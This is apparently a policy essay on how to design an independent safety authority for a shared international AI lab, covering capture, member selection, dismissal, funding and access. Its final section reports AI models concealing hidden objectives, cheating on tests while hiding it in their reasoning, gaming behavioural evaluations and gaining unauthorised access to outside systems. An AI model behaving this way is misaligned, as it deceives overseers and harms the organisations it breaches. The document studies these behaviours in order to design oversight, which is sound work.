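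That same month the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an inspector to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the inspector had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If that is true, the pressure continued at least two years after the reorganisation. The inspector appears to have judged independently, which is some improvement on the 2013 case.

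### How member states could do it

Governments would have less daily contact with the authority than management, but more power over its future, because they would nominate its members and fund it. A government that nominates someone who already shares its views never has to give an instruction, so outsiders would find it very hard to prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Seconded staff return to a ministry that decides their next post. Governments can also use them to gather intelligence, as the dispute over the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq showed.

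Security clearances are a less obvious way for a member state to capture the authority. If the lab's models are secret, the host government may decide who can see them, and it can refuse someone without giving reasons. The UN had a similar problem in the early 1950s, when the United States began loyalty investigations of Americans working there. Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. The dismissals changed who worked at the UN, even though its charter forbade it to take instructions from governments.

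States may also want opposite things from the authority. The leading member might want speed, because it has paid the most or fears a competitor outside the lab. Another member with its own AI programme might prefer delay, to give its companies time to catch up. Its nominees could also learn from the safety cases they criticise.

A government may sincerely believe a safety objection that also serves its interests. Heavy trucks can damage roads, and in the early 1930s American states limited their weight. Stigler found that the limits were higher in states where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. By his figures, an extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so concern about damage probably mattered too. Carpenter and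 Moss criticise Stigler for inferring the purpose of rules from their effects. Likewise, if a government gains from delaying the lab, that gain alone should not be taken as proof of its motive.

Trade law offers a better way to test such objections. Under World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may choose how much risk to accept, but it must base restrictions on a scientific assessment. It also may not disguise a trade barrier by treating comparable risks differently. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, partly because Australia admitted frozen bait herring and live ornamental fish, which were at least as risky.

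The authority could also ask whether an objecting government requires the same safeguard for comparable models at home, though the answer may be secret. If the government does not require it, the authority has reason to demand better evidence for the objection, but not to dismiss it, because a hypocritical government can still be right about the danger.

### Which captor is likelier?

Management is probably more likely than member states to capture the authority. It would meet the authority every day, it has a fairly consistent interest in going ahead, and it can influence examiners without planning to. A government would have to act through its nominees or win over other governments, and would probably do so only for a few major decisions.

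However, capture by states could do more damage. The governing board could notice if management captured some of the examiners and replace them, but if the leading states captured the authority, the board that should repair it would consist largely of the same governments. The authority would be weakest when those states and management both wanted a release.

The usual safeguards affect the two captors differently:

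| Safeguard | Capture by management | Capture by member states |
|---|---|---|
| Secondment from governments | Reduces it, because the next job is at home | Worsens it, because the home government controls that job |
| Permanent careers in the authority | Worsens it, as examiners and engineers become close colleagues | Reduces it, because staff need nothing from their governments |
| Fixed terms without renewal | Reduces familiarity, but worsens the temptation of a job in the lab | Reduces pressure over reappointment, but worsens it over the next post |
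| Bans on later employment by the lab | Reduces it | Worsens it if governments are the main employers left |
| Published reasons | Reduces it, because outside experts can spot weak arguments | Reduces secret instructions, but worsens pressure on individuals if their votes are public |
| A second reviewing body | Reduces it if the body checks approvals, but worsens it if the body only hears appeals against refusals | Reduces it if different people appoint the body, but worsens it if a rival gains another chance to block |

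Publishing reasons has the fewest drawbacks, particularly if the members sign them jointly and leave out technical secrets. The employment rules are harder to get right. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a blanket ban on later jobs is usually less efficient than making permission depend on what the regulator reported. An AI lab might let examiners who had reported serious problems join its staff at once, and make the others wait. But some examiners might then exaggerate problems to improve their job prospects, which would suit a rival state. A paid waiting period for everyone, covering jobs at both the lab and national AI programmes, would be cruder but harder to exploit.

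### Can one design resist both?

Requiring more examiners to approve a model makes it harder for management to push the model through but easier for a rival state to block it. Suppose each examiner has a 10% chance of being under management's influence and a 10% chance of being under the rival's. With one examiner, management and the rival each have a 10% chance of success. If two examiners must both approve, management needs to influence both, so its chance falls to 1%. The rival needs only one, so its chance rises to 19%. With three examiners and a majority vote, each side needs two, and both chances are 2.8%.

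A single design can therefore resist both member states and management to some extent, but the calculation assumes that influencing one examiner doesn't make it easier to influence the next. Three examiners who rely on the same test report from management would probably all make the same mistake. The founders could reduce this problem by choosing examiners with different weaknesses, such as a permanent member of staff, an academic on a fixed term and a specialist from another hazardous industry, and by having them test the model separately.

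Member states might protect the authority by keeping each other in check, as they did when the United States failed to block Mohamed ElBaradei's reappointment as head of the IAEA.

Laffont and Tirole, however, find that pressures from several interest groups may add to each other instead of cancelling out. In an AI lab this could happen because the groups want different evidence hidden. Management would want the authority to stay silent when tests show that a model is dangerous, and a rival state would want the same when they show that it is safe. An authority that gave in to both would withhold clear findings in either direction, which are the ones that matter most.

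Rivalry between member states protects the authority mainly from actions that need wide agreement, such as dismissing its head. It harms the authority when routine work, such as clearing a new examiner, needs every government's consent. The treaty should therefore make it hard for states to punish the authority and let it do its routine work without their consent. Rivalry also gives no protection when the states agree, as they might about a model that all of them want to use.

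Keeping governments at a distance does not protect the authority from management. Veltrop and de Haan warn that supervisors free of political control face a greater risk of capture by the industry they supervise. But they also cite research finding that political interference made supervisors too lenient before almost all the major financial crises of the 1990s. An AI lab's member states should be able to inspect the authority's files and question its reasoning in public, but not tell it what to decide.

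## Should members be chosen for nationality or for technical merit?

A government can probably steer the safety authority most easily by helping to choose its members. Article 101 of the UN Charter, written in 1945, makes "efficiency, competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring staff, with due regard to recruiting them from as many parts of the world as possible. Although this rule puts merit first, governments have often competed for senior posts.

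### How the UN fills its senior posts

The UN's yearbooks list the holders of its roughly 80 most senior Secretariat posts. Between 1947 and 2007, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland held the most relative to their populations. Sweden had about 0.1% of the world's people and 4.3% of the posts, while China averaged about 1% of the posts. In 2007, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still held 47% of the posts, with 12% of the world's population.

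Merit may explain part of this, since countries with more graduates held more posts. But the best predictor of a country's gains over time was its diplomatic effort. Each additional percentage point in a country's share of the world's embassies was associated with an increase of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in its share of senior posts. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the many accounts of governments lobbying for their own nationals.

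Across 35 UN bodies, staff as a whole became more representative of the world's population between 1997 and 2015. Leaders still seem to influence the mix of nationalities, however. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of the staff rose significantly when one of its nationals was in charge. The head of an AI safety authority should therefore not have sole control over hiring.

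Under a UN General Assembly rule, nobody should normally succeed a compatriot in a senior post, and no state should monopolise one, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. Yet Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) reports that France has long held the senior post in peacekeeping, the United States in political affairs, Russia in counter-terrorism and Britain in humanitarian affairs. In a shared lab, the largest contributors could easily come to regard certain seats on the safety authority as theirs.

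### The UN's AI panel

The UN recently had to choose AI experts for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes reports but cannot stop anything. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, according to a voting record from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 79. UNO GV* (2025). No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve.

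UN Secretary-General António Guterres reported in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 candidates answered an open call for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, and that three UN bodies reviewed them. He then proposed a complete list of members, with two people each from Germany and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

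Governments no longer all agreed once they had names to vote on. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States voted against, calling the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Voting on the whole list made it hard for governments to block individual nominees, but it also gave Ukraine no way to have its complaint examined. A safety authority could keep the single vote and have a separate committee hear objections to particular candidates first.

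The limit on employers proved fairly weak. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries. Those countries had wanted governments to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel in September 2026. His investigation concerned the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A cap on employers does not cover such ties, so the authority's candidates should also have to disclose grants, shares and past jobs before they are appointed.

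### Who counts as an expert?

Most people who have trained a frontier model work in a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. A nationality limit therefore excludes many of the best-informed candidates, and a ban on former lab staff would exclude most of the rest. It seems better to accept some former staff, require them to sell their shares, and exclude them from decisions about models they helped to build.

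There is also no agreed qualification for judging AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a strong publication record in machine learning as proof that someone can judge it. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts were more worried. Learning about the risks may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have read more.

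Whoever defines technical merit partly decides how strict the authority will be. Requiring a background in AI safety research would tend to select members who are more worried about AI risk than those selected for distinction in machine learning. A selection committee could reduce this problem by asking every candidate to review the same past safety case, which has known flaws, and seeing who finds them. This would test skill more than opinion, but only for kinds of flaws that someone has found before.

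Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the US government's AI testing centre, independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and defence testing agencies. These are all American because she was designing an American project. An international lab could also recruit from the government AI institutes of countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore, provided the recruits resigned from those institutes first. Otherwise they would have the same divided loyalties as seconded staff.

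### Four ways to choose

National nomination is the simplest method, and a government may accept a veto it dislikes more readily if its own nominee supported it. But the quality of the members then depends on who governs each country. Across more than 1,600 senior UN appointments between 1950 and 2022, populist governments of powerful countries were significantly more likely than others to send underqualified people.

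Experts can screen candidates for technical merit by drawing up a shortlist before politicians choose. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons facilities but can only make recommendations. By law, its members must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president nominate members, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three of the five may belong to the same political party, and an international lab could set a similar limit on nationality. The lab would have no single academy to provide a shortlist, so its founders might ask several to draw one up together.

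Reserving seats by region guarantees geographic breadth, but it can leave voters no choice when a region puts forward only as many candidates as it has seats. In 2024 the General Assembly elected seven countries to a committee on the UN's programmes. According to United Nations records, the African, Latin American and Western groups each had exactly as many candidates as seats. Only the Eastern European seat was contested, and Russia won it over Lithuania. Uncontested seats matter less on a committee of governments than they would on a body whose members have to understand a training run.

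The fourth method is to draw lots among qualified candidates, so that no government can promise a seat or be sure of getting one. Suppose a pool of 20 candidates includes four whom one government controls, and the lab draws five members at random. That government has about a 3% chance of getting a majority of at least three seats. But if approving a model takes four votes, two members can block it, and the government has about a 25% chance of getting at least two seats. A lottery is much better at preventing a takeover than at preventing obstruction, and it prevents neither if the government can fill the pool with candidates it controls.

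The founders could have a committee of scientists test candidates and propose a pool, which the governing board would approve or reject as a whole before anyone knew who would serve. The lab would then draw members by lot, taking no more than one from any country or former employer. It would need separate draws for specialities such as security and model testing, because a single draw might produce five people with the same skills. The best candidate might still not be drawn, which is a real drawback when so few people are qualified.

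### How member states removed José Bustani

Choosing members carefully offers little protection if governments can dismiss them later. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons. In May 2000 its member states reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005.

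In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, asked Bustani to resign, accusing him of poor financial management and damaging staff morale, among other things. He has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the US government was making its case for war. American officials denied this.

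The United States first put a no-confidence motion against Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council. It won 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, but failed because it needed two-thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, where only votes for and against counted. On 22 April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the countries taking part had supported his removal, so the motion would have failed under the Council's rule.

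Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which also hears staff disputes at CERN and the IAEA. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision beyond the tribunal's reach, and that the organization's head was not a member of staff. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges rejected both arguments and called the stated reasons for the dismissal extremely vague. They reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if states could end a fixed term whenever they liked. Grave misconduct might exceptionally justify removal, but only after the official had defended the case before an independent and impartial body.

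The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay to the end of his term, plus €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and by then the OPCW had been under a new head for about a year. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, a legal case note, points out that the head of an international organisation is an office-holder as well as an employee. The award compensated Bustani as an employee, but the United States had still changed who held the office. A safety authority's members would need a tribunal that could rule on a dismissal before they left and keep them in post.

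The treaty should also name that tribunal. The OPCW could contest the judges' jurisdiction because its rules did not expressly cover its head. UNESCO had noticed a similar gap in 1999 and closed it with a clause in its director-general's contract.

### How empty seats stopped the WTO's appeals

Governments can also disable a body without dismissing anyone, by blocking appointments to it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven members, and three of them heard each appeal in a trade dispute. Members served four-year terms and could be reappointed once. Each appointment needed consensus, so any one country could block it.

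In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, because it objected to how he had decided cases. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every attempt to fill vacancies, as described in *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one member. The trade lawyer Henry Gao had written the day before that a case required at least three.

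The treaty already required that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", but it provided no way to fill them over an objection. More than 20 countries argued that the requirement obliged the United States to cooperate. American diplomats replied by quoting other parts of the treaty that they said the Appellate Body had broken, such as the 90-day limit on appeals.

The deadlock has lasted almost seven years. On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected for the 102nd time a proposal to start filling the seats, although 132 members supported it, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some countries have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* proposes that the WTO's General Council appoint a smaller number of members, by majority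 vote if necessary. The paper acknowledges that other countries worry about weakening consensus and losing leverage for reform.

An appeal court with no members helps whichever side has lost. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

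### Terms, dismissal and vacancies

An AI lab should therefore decide in advance what happens when the authority has too few members to vote. If models could proceed, a government in a hurry would have a reason to keep seats empty, and so would a government that wanted delay if hold points stayed closed. Keeping them closed is safer, but only if no government can block appointments. The approved pool prevents this because the lab would draw the next member from it automatically when a term ended, with no further vote. If the board failed to approve a new pool on time, the old one would remain in use.

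Members should serve a single fixed term, because governments can use reappointment to punish a decision, as Chang's case shows. If five members served staggered five-year terms, only one seat would normally change hands each year. The first members could draw lots for terms of different lengths, as at the WTO, where three of the first seven terms ended after two years. Members with longer terms would worry less about their next job, but their knowledge of AI would go out of date.

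Departing members also need a right to stay on briefly. The Appellate Body let former members finish the appeals they had started, under a rule it had written itself. The United States objected that only the member states could decide who served, and gave this as a main reason for blocking new appointments. The lab's founders should put the right in the treaty and limit it to perhaps six months. A longer period would tempt governments that liked a member to delay appointing a successor.

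Dismissal should require proof of serious misconduct, incapacity or a concealed conflict of interest. Member states could bring the charge, but an independent tribunal would decide it within a fixed time. The member would keep voting until the tribunal ruled, unless it ordered a suspension. An unpopular safety judgment would never be a ground for removal. In 2025, by contrast, the American president was able to dismiss a nuclear commissioner without alleging misconduct. The drawback is that a mediocre member would stay until the term ended, though with only one vote in five.

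These protections would be hard to sustain if governments had no other remedy for a decision they thought wrong. The United States listed 56 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which it believed the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers. Many countries disagreed. Overturning an appeal ruling required a consensus that included the winning side, so blocking appointments was one of the few ways the United States could apply pressure.

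## How should the authority be paid for?

A government that cannot dismiss the authority's members may still be able to stop their pay. International bodies get most of their money from member states, either as assessed contributions, which are compulsory and set by an agreed scale, or as voluntary gifts. The US assessed share of the UN's regular budget, for example, has been 22% since 2000, according to *UN Internal Oversight* (2011), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Many UN funds and programmes, such as UNICEF, rely mainly on gifts. Most organisations also keep a reserve in case money arrives late.

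Each source of funding gives governments a different kind of leverage. Members can pay their assessed shares late, freeze the total assessment or earmark their gifts, as they can at the IAEA. A donor can also stop giving without breaking any obligation. A reserve would let the authority keep working for a while when payments fall short, but members may keep it small or ask for unspent money back. The UN has to credit unspent funds to its members, so it cannot easily save in a good year for a bad one.

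### What a ring fence has to cover

A ring-fenced budget is money set aside for one purpose, which nobody else can reduce, delay or divert until the funding period ends. For a safety authority, this protection has to cover the total budget, the release of the money, hiring, and computing power for the authority's own tests. NASA's safety staff did not even have a protected total, because the programmes they checked decided how much safety work to buy.

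An AI lab's treaty should protect the authority's total budget and also let it draw on its account without anyone's approval, because money already set aside can still be withheld. In the United States, inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from inside, and a central council trains and supports these inspectors. In September 2025 the council told Congress that the White House budget office would not release the council's money for the coming year, although it was already in the council's account. The council could not operate without that money, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, an article by the advocacy group CREW.

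The authority's hiring needs protection separate from its budget. *Weakening the watchdogs*, by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, points out that the US administration can shrink the offices of inspectors general by leaving posts empty, even if Congress maintains their funding. The group's analysis of Cabinet departments, *Oversight diminished* (2026), found that inspectors general were completing fewer audits and investigations as their staffs shrank.

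The fence also has to cover computing power, because management could otherwise withhold it, as OpenAI reportedly did from its superalignment team.

### The UN's auditors

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), created in 1994, audits and investigates the UN from inside. Its head has strong personal protection, serving a single five-year term and facing removal only for cause and with the General Assembly's approval. Its funding was much less secure. GAO's *United Nations* (2006) found that OIOS depended on the regular budget and 12 other revenue streams, and that UN rules made it hard to move money between them when a new risk appeared.

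Worse, OIOS could audit UN funds and programmes only with their managers' permission, and had to negotiate payment with those managers. Some managers avoided audits by refusing to pay. This kept OIOS away from high-risk parts of the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food and medicine. Investigators later found that billions of dollars had been misused.

In 2006 the UN General Assembly created a committee of outside experts to review OIOS's budget and plans. GAO welcomed this in 2011, but noted that the payment arrangements for some audits still failed professional standards of independence. In July 2011, 62 of OIOS's 327 posts were empty, and it could not make the final decision on its own senior appointments. OIOS's *How we work* still describes its head as having only "a certain degree of autonomy and control" over staff and resources. GAO has a similar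 problem, since its own inspector general wants "increased budget independence" from it, according to GAO OIG (2026).

In 2025 unpaid contributions, above all from the United States, left the UN short of cash, and the Secretary-General proposed cuts throughout the Secretariat. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025) records that the plan removed 41 of the 264 posts in the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), or 15.5%, in line with cuts elsewhere. The committee did not object, but warned that the office might need more money later.

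Meanwhile, OIOS received a record 2,051 cases for investigation in 2025, up from 1,765 two years earlier, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Proposed budget of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2026). It expects to finish 41 peacekeeping audits in the year from July 2026, rather than the 48 it would have planned with full staffing. It is also postponing some audits of departments that are reorganising, to give them time to settle, though the committee cautioned that reorganisation can create new risks there.

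OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) reports that nobody improperly limited its work or independence in 2025. This is plausible because the cuts do not seem to have been aimed at the auditors. An AI lab could similarly weaken its safety authority without any hostility towards it, by cutting every department by 15% in a bad year. The authority would lose examiners just as the lab was reorganising and losing experienced engineers. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2016) had warned that underfunding can threaten auditors' independence.

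### The IMF pays for its own critics

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, pays for the office that evaluates it. The Independent Evaluation Office, founded in 2001, has a separate budget approved by the IMF's Executive Board rather than by its management. The office spent $7.18 million in its 2025 financial year and has 18 posts, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It can carry some unspent money into the next year, and its director chooses what to evaluate.

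This has worked fairly well. In *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability*, an outside review, García-Silva, Sembene and Jin (2024) judged the office adequately funded but criticised rigid hiring rules. About 60% of the IMF staff who answered a survey considered the office independent or very independent, down some 20 percentage points from 2017, though only about 10–15% of those surveyed replied.

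The office's budget has not grown in real terms since 2011, however, and the reviewers suggested that the Board consider an increase like the one the IMF itself had received. The office has no veto, and its rules bar it from interfering with current operations. IMF management therefore has much less reason to underfund it than an AI lab's management would have to underfund a body that could halt a training run. The IMF's experience shows that an organisation can pay for honest criticism of its past work, but it is weaker evidence that one can pay for a body with the power to stop its work.

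### Five ways to pay

A fixed share of the lab's budget would let the authority grow with the lab. If a European lab spent €11 billion a year, roughly what the Centre for Future Generations expects, 2% would give the authority €220 million. But the authority would lose funding whenever the lab shrank, perhaps because a stop order had made members less willing to fund the lab. Management could also reduce the authority's funding by moving work to contractors. The founders could limit both problems by guaranteeing the authority a minimum sum and counting contractors and donated chips as part of the lab's budget.

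A multi-year grant avoids annual bargaining, but the authority may become more cautious about refusals as the grant's end date approaches. The governing board could reduce this pressure by agreeing each five-year grant two years before the previous one ends. A fixed sum also suits salaries better than computing, because the authority may need several times as many chips within five years.

An endowment is invested capital whose income pays for the work. It gives governments the least leverage over the authority, but at a 4% return, the authority would need €5.5 billion to spend €220 million a year. The founders would probably prefer to spend that money on chips. The endowment could not hold shares in AI companies, because the authority would then have a financial interest in the industry's success.

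Bank supervisors often charge a levy on the banks they oversee. The law requires banks to pay, so a bank cannot end an inspection by withholding the money. With only one lab to supervise, though, a levy is much the same as a fixed share of that lab's budget. A fee for each safety case would reward the authority for handling more of them. A levy also does not protect staff from cuts. Premiums from banks fund the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many of them, yet it lost 20% of its staff in 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

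Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a pooled fund, run by an independent body, so that no company directly pays the people who check it. The same body would judge companies' public answers about who controls their systems. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the body's money, and the body would need two years' funding before publishing its first judgment.

In a shared lab, states would contribute to the pool, and the 20% limit could apply to the authority's funding even if one country paid for most of the lab. With nine founders, the largest would pay €44 million of the authority's €220 million, and the other eight would pay an average of €22 million each. Most of the likely founders could afford this, and it would greatly reduce the largest member's leverage. The best arrangement is probably to set the amount as a fixed share with a minimum, have the board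 commit it for several years, and collect it through a pool with capped contributions.

### A standards body paid for by AI companies

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, as first reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough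 support within the Trump administration.

The AI companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Fees from those firms fund FINRA, but it has two protections that the plan seems to lack. Most firms that deal with the public must belong to it by law, so they cannot leave to avoid a penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, also supervises it. If three AI companies paid equally for a voluntary body, any one of them could remove a third of its income by leaving.

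Critics have attacked the plan from both sides. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published two months earlier, argued that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on design choices. The companies have not yet set out one of these, the body's enforcement powers. Common testing standards would still be useful to a shared lab, whose safety authority could adopt the good ones without relying on the companies' money.

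### How long a reserve would last

Suppose the authority has a reserve equal to 18 months' spending, and one member provides 52% of its contributions, equal to the American share of the votes in MacAskill's plan. That member then stops paying after a refusal it dislikes. If the other members keep paying and the authority keeps spending at the same rate, the reserve has to cover 52% of spending each month, so it lasts 18 ÷ 0.52, or about 35 months.

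That is long enough for the authority to finish its investigation and for the other members to arrange new funding. With the 20% limit on contributions, the same reserve would last 90 months. If members providing another 20% of the funding joined the 52% member in withholding their money, the reserve would last only 25 months.

None of this helps if management also controls the authority's computing time. Suppose a full set of tests on a new model takes 2 million chip-hours. With 2,000 chips, the authority would finish in about 42 days. If management cut the authority to 200 chips, citing a shortage, the tests would take almost 14 months, even with the authority's reserve untouched. Its examiners would have little to do in the meantime, and at the industry's recent pace of a major model about every 110 days, three more models would arrive before the authority had finished with the first.

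The treaty should give the authority a fixed percentage of the lab's computing capacity, recalculated as that capacity changes, on chips whose schedule the authority controls. Otherwise, management could withhold the computing power the authority needs for its tests. Hold points offer some protection, because withholding it would delay management's own model. But management could blame the authority for the delay, and the authority would still lack the computing power to examine models already in use inside the lab. Renting chips from a cloud company is a poor alternative, since the lab would have to copy its secret weights to someone else's data centre.

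### Does guaranteed money remove accountability?

An authority with guaranteed funding may become slow or wasteful, and governments normally use budgets to correct public bodies that perform badly. The record of the UN's internal auditor, OIOS, gives this objection some support. In 2006, OIOS complained of inadequate resources, but GAO reported that it had no method for working out how many staff it needed. It also had no compulsory training programme. A larger guaranteed budget would not have fixed either problem.

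Outside auditors could check the authority's accounts, staffing and use of chips every year. Some UN organisations appoint a member state's national audit office to do this kind of work for a fixed term. The auditors should be free to report that the authority bought testing equipment it never used, but not that it should have approved a particular model.

A periodic review could judge the quality of the work. By 2024 the IMF's evaluation office had had four such reviews. García-Silva and colleagues found that its evaluations were too long and too slow, and that it chose topics without clear criteria. The office responded in 2025 with its first written evaluation policy. The Board had also approved three more staff posts, which the office paid for by spending less on contractors. Both changes followed from the review, and neither required the Board to threaten the office's budget.

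The lab's governing board could commission a similar review every five years from people who have no role in the lab. Its findings should affect only the next funding period, so that member governments cannot use a critical review to punish a recent refusal. A majority willing to wait could still shrink the authority at each renewal, but only openly and long after the refusal that provoked it.

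## What must the authority be able to see?

An authority with its own money and chips can still miss a danger if management shows it only a finished model. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

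The authority would need at least eight kinds of access:

| Access | What it shows | A danger the authority could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | What the model can do and how it answers | A model that gives users working instructions for a weapon |
| Written reasoning | The steps a model writes down before it acts | A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test |
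| Weights and internal activity | Signals inside the model, and how a copy behaves after further training | A model that conceals an ability or an aim and never writes about it |
| Training data and logs | What the lab taught the model and rewarded it for | Training that taught the model to cheat on its safety tests |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | How abilities and behaviour develop | A model that breaks into other systems long before it is finished |
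| Internal uses | Who uses a model inside the lab, and with what permissions | A model that tampers with its successor |
| Incident records | Past failures and the lab's response | Minor failures that together form a pattern |
| Private interviews with staff | Doubts and pressures that nobody has written down | A manager who tells engineers to ignore a bad result |

### Why questioning the model is not enough

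In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much auditors' access to a model matters. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers and to hide this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to prove much, and the fourth may have been unlucky or less skilled.

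Written reasoning is much easier to examine than weights, but it can mislead. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. Examiners who read the reasoning also need the training logs, to check whether the lab ever graded what the model wrote. Test scores can mislead too, because, as Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game behavioural tests.

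Examiners also need to test the agents the lab uses, not just the model. An agent combines a model with other software, called a harness, and a good harness can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made this point in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

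Some dangers come from how the lab runs its models. Apollo Research gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover every deployment, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Testing the model would not reveal either.

### Having the records and understanding them

Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers took from May to July 2026 to understand what they had seen in the Hugging Face incident. Tests of the finished model would not have helped, because the incident happened much earlier in development. A safety authority should keep its own copy of the logs, so that it can search them without asking management, and should have staff whose job is to compare runs.

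Anthropic had a similar experience with its own records, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while assembling material requested by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

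Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no new case of similar severity. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 85 working years, so an authority would have to use AI for this too. If it used only the lab's own models, they might share a blind spot with the model under examination. The authority could reduce this risk by adding models from other developers and having people read a random sample.

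Failures can also last a long time when nobody is looking for them. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

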